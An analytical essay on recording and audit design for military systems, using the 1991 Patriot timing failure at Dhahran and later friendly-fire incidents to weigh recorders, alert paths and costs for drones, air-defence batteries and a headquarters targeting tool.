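On 11 February 1991 the Army's Patriot office received Israeli data showing a 20% shift after eight hours. Its officials knew that the system would lose track of a Scud when the shift reached 50%. Because the shift grows in proportion to time, it would reach 50% after 20 hours (8 × 50/20), but they did not do this calculation. They assumed that nobody ran a battery for that long. On 16 February they released corrected software, and on 21 February they warned users about "very long run times" without giving a number of hours.

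By 25 February a battery at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, had been running for over 100 hours. That day it failed to track an incoming Scud, which hit a barracks and killed 28 American soldiers. The corrected software arrived the next day. Restarting the system every few hours, which took 60 to 90 seconds each time, would have prevented the error from building up. Recordings had revealed the error two weeks earlier. The Army might also have learned from recordings of American batteries that its own crews ran their systems for days.

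### Claims that nobody could check

Without the missing recordings, the Army also could not establish how many Scuds the Patriot had destroyed. The official success rate fell from 100% during the war to 96%, 80%, 70% and finally 52%, and the Army had high confidence in only 25%, according to the House Committee on Government Operations' *Performance of the Patriot Missile System*.

The substitutes for recorded data were poor. *Evaluation of U.S. Army Assessment of Patriot Antitactical Missile Effectiveness* (Hildreth, 1992) found that crews could print a missile's track only by pressing a button during the engagement, and that such printouts existed for about a fifth of the claimed warhead kills. One of the two main documents behind the 70% claim was a spreadsheet the Army had compiled from telephone calls. Davis (1992) told Congress in *Operation Desert Storm* that in several cases crews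 had reported destroying more warheads than Iraq had launched missiles. The other main document relied on one engineer, who spent 24 days in Saudi Arabia and reached impact sites days or weeks late, often after the craters had been filled in.

Television footage did not settle the matter either. The physicist Theodore Postol used it to argue that nearly all the Patriots had missed. But experts told GAO that news cameras, at 30 frames per second, were too slow, because a Patriot and its target could move up to 70 metres relative to each other within a single video field. Test ranges use 120 to 250 frames per second (GAO, *Postol's Video Analysis*, 1992). GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (September 1992) concluded that there were not enough data to determine how well the Patriot had performed. It found strong evidence of success for about 9% of engagements and weaker evidence for another 16%.

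Recorders would have answered only some of these questions. The Patriot's computer registered a "probable kill" even when the warhead exploded at up to six times the distance at which it was likely to work, and a recorder would have preserved that mistake. Investigators also needed complete radar tracks, high-speed cameras and prompt searches on the ground. The Army argued that it had been fighting a war, not running a test range. That defence is fair for the cameras but weaker for the recorders, which commanders already had.

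### Recording a battery without endangering it

The commanders had some reason to fear that a recorder would shut down a Patriot battery. The Patriot's computer followed a 1970s design with limited capacity, and the Army changed its software six times during the conflict, which left little time to test a recorder with each version. GAO reports no case in which a recorder shut a battery down. Each software change took a battery out of action for one to two hours. The six changes together took 6 to 12 hours, as long as 240 to 480 restarts of 90 seconds each. But a commander can choose when to install software, while a recorder is most likely to overload the computer during an attack, when a 90-second restart would outlast a whole engagement of about 25 seconds.

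A recorder can stop the computer it serves by making it wait for a reply, taking up its processor time, overloading a shared power supply or sending it bad data. Most of these risks go away if the recorder has its own power supply, receives radar data through a passive splitter on the cable and has no way to send anything back. The recorder's own ports still need protection, since the HACMS testers attacked a helicopter through the port for its log drive. The splitter can also fail, so the battery's crew needs a way to bypass it.

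Testing can then put a limit on the remaining risk. If a recorder caused one shutdown per 1,000 hours, the chance of seeing none in T hours would be

P = e^(−T/1000)

If the recorder caused one 90-second restart per 1,000 hours, the battery would be unavailable for 0.0025% of the time, whereas the timing fault made the battery useless against Scuds after 20 hours. At that restart rate, the chance of seeing no recorder-induced shutdown falls to 5% at about 3,000 hours, so six batteries that ran for three weeks without one would be good evidence of a lower rate. The tests should include the worst moments, such as a full drive or a severed cable during a simulated attack.

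The battery should also fire without waiting for the recorder, because a faulty recorder might never confirm that it has stored the record. Beshane's program needed 16 milliseconds to confirm a stored record, and a fixed delay of that length would matter little, since a Scud travels about 32 metres in that time. If the battery doesn't wait, however, a sudden loss of power could erase the last few entries.

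Because soldiers guard a battery, an adversary is most likely to attack it by getting an implant into a software update, and six updates in one short war give six opportunities to do so. The recorder should therefore copy the radar signal, the crew's switch settings and the launch commands outside the main computer. A sensor on each launcher could also compare every launch with the crew's own command.

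An alert should reach the crew by wire, because a battery's outside links are unreliable. On 22 March 2003 a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to Kuwait, killing both crew members. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) states that the Patriot crew's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. A Pentagon advisory board later wrote that a Patriot battery "can be very much alone", as MIT Technology Review reported. A neighbouring battery is still worth using as a second path for alerts.

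A small alert radio makes a battery only slightly easier to detect while its powerful radar is on. When the crew turns the radar off to hide, the alert radio must stop transmitting too. Patriot crews know the danger of being located by their transmissions, and the crew that shot down the Tornado in 2003 fired because its system had misidentified the aircraft as a missile that homes in on radar.

Shutting a battery down because of an alarm would leave the people it protects exposed, so a better response is to reduce its automation. Patriot batteries in Israel did this in the Gulf War, switching from automatic to semi-automatic operation on 26 January 1991 after the computer had wasted missiles on debris. But semi-automatic operation gives the crew more to do within the same 25 seconds.

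Batteries also need good records because air defences sometimes shoot down friendly aircraft. After the Tornado's loss, British investigators used the aircraft's data recorder and shared information with the US Army. They concluded that the Tornado's identification system had failed, most likely because of a power fault that the cockpit did not display. In March 2026 three American F-15Es were shot down over Kuwait. US Central Command first blamed Kuwaiti "air defenses", and Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* later reported that investigators suspected at least one Kuwaiti fighter. Investigators can tell whether a battery fired by counting the missiles left on each launcher, but they need a record to explain why it fired.

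### A headquarters targeting tool

A headquarters has mains power, cable connections and room for more servers, so weight and radio emissions hardly matter. The most likely adversary is an administrator, an intruder with an administrator's password, or a unit trying to hide a mistake. The recorder should therefore run on servers that a different organization administers, behind a one-way link.

The capture points are the incoming intelligence with its dates, each request to an AI model and its answer, the operators' screens, and the approvals. Screens need the most storage, at 2.25 GB an hour each, or 54 GB a day for one screen and 2.7 TB a day for 50. A headquarters can afford that much storage if it deletes routine footage after some months. The tool can also wait for the recorder to store an approval before sending the order, since nobody would notice a 16-millisecond delay after a decision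 that took minutes.

Emission monitors are unproven on machines this complex. A cheaper check is to compare the copies from the network with the tool's own log and report any mismatch over a separate network to a security team outside the command. The headquarters gives up secrecy and convenience. A spy who obtained the screen recordings would learn almost everything about how the force chooses targets, and the tool's administrators could no longer repair the recorder themselves.

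The financial cost is harder to estimate. DefenseScoop reports that GAO found cost and schedule data lacking for the Army's network modernization, including its new command-and-control system. If the Army lacks those figures for whole projects, it is unlikely to know how much a recorder would add to the cost.

| | Small expendable drone | Air-defence battery | Headquarters targeting tool |
|---|---|---|---|
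| Likeliest adversary | Enemy who finds the wreck, since most drones fall short of the target | Implant in a software update, since guards keep most people away from the hardware | Administrator or stolen password, since one account may reach everything |
| Recorder | On the ground, with a memory card on board, since the drone seldom returns | Separate box with its own power, since its faults must not stop the battery | Another organization's servers, since the tool's own staff may be the problem |
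| Capture points | Camera cable and ground receiver | Radar cable, crew's switches and launch commands | Intelligence feeds, model requests, screens and approvals |
| Sensors | None, to save weight and money | Case sensors on the recorder, launch sensors on the launchers | Comparison of network copies with the tool's log |
| Alert path | A gap in the hashes, since a second radio costs too much | Wire to the crew, then radio to the next battery, since outside links fail | Separate network to a team outside the command |
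| Given up | Most evidence of how an intruder got in | The last entries before a power failure; time for tests | Secrecy, storage and easy repairs |

### Upkeep and testing

Operating and support make up about 70% of a US weapon system's lifetime cost, according to GAO. If a battery's recorder followed the same pattern, $30,000 for development and purchase would be followed by about $70,000 for repairs, spare parts, new keys and training. Expendable drones need little upkeep, but someone still has to manage keys for 150,000 of them.

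Neglected equipment can be worse than none if people still rely on it. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 and narrowly missed another. The Navy's inquiry found a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025). Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* reports that the ship had repeatedly lost its data link and that the crew on duty did not clearly understand which identification functions were working. The Navy then spent $55 million fixing deficiencies in the ship's Aegis combat system, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025). An alert system that fails silently would mislead its users in the same way, so crews should trigger a test alarm regularly.

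Realistic tests may become harder to arrange. Pentagon test officials told GAO (2026) that the services could use a faster acquisition route to avoid some operational testing. A new recorder on an existing weapon could easily be fielded without such tests, even though the Patriot commanders' fear shows why it needs them.

### Spending the money on prevention instead

Some engineers would rather spend the whole budget on keeping intruders out. An isolated mission computer might prevent a strike on a bus, whereas a record cannot undo one. HACMS showed that good isolation can hold even against attackers with root access in one partition. This argument is strong for a $2,300 drone, which has little room for added weight or cost.

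No intruder was involved at Dhahran, so perfect isolation would have left the timing error in place. Recorded data exposed the error. Armed forces also need records to find out whether their preventive measures work. Without such records, the Army spent more than a year defending success rates that its evidence could not support.

A simple model shows how the two kinds of spending combine. Let c be the number of new dangerous flaws a year and n the average number of incidents each flaw causes before someone finds it. The expected number of incidents a year is c × n.

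| Spending | Flaws a year (c) | Incidents per flaw (n) | Incidents a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Prevention halves the flaws | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Recording halves the repeats | 2 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Both | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The model's numbers are invented, but it shows that the cheaper halving is the better purchase. Recording is worthwhile when many copies of a system share a flaw, as 150,000 identical drones would, and someone acts on the data quickly. If the first incident is the catastrophe, recording does nothing to reduce the harm, and the money should go to prevention.

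Prevention also does little against an owner who wants to hide something, because the owner already has lawful access. A headquarters therefore has reason to pay for an outside recorder even if its defences are excellent. For the cheapest drones, money should go first to securing the software they all share, and then to hashes and a ground recorder, which add almost no weight. The Army eventually paid for both computing power and recording in the Patriot, through an upgrade that it began fielding in December 1995 with larger weapons control computers and built-in data recorders, according to Lang (2017) in *SMDC History*.
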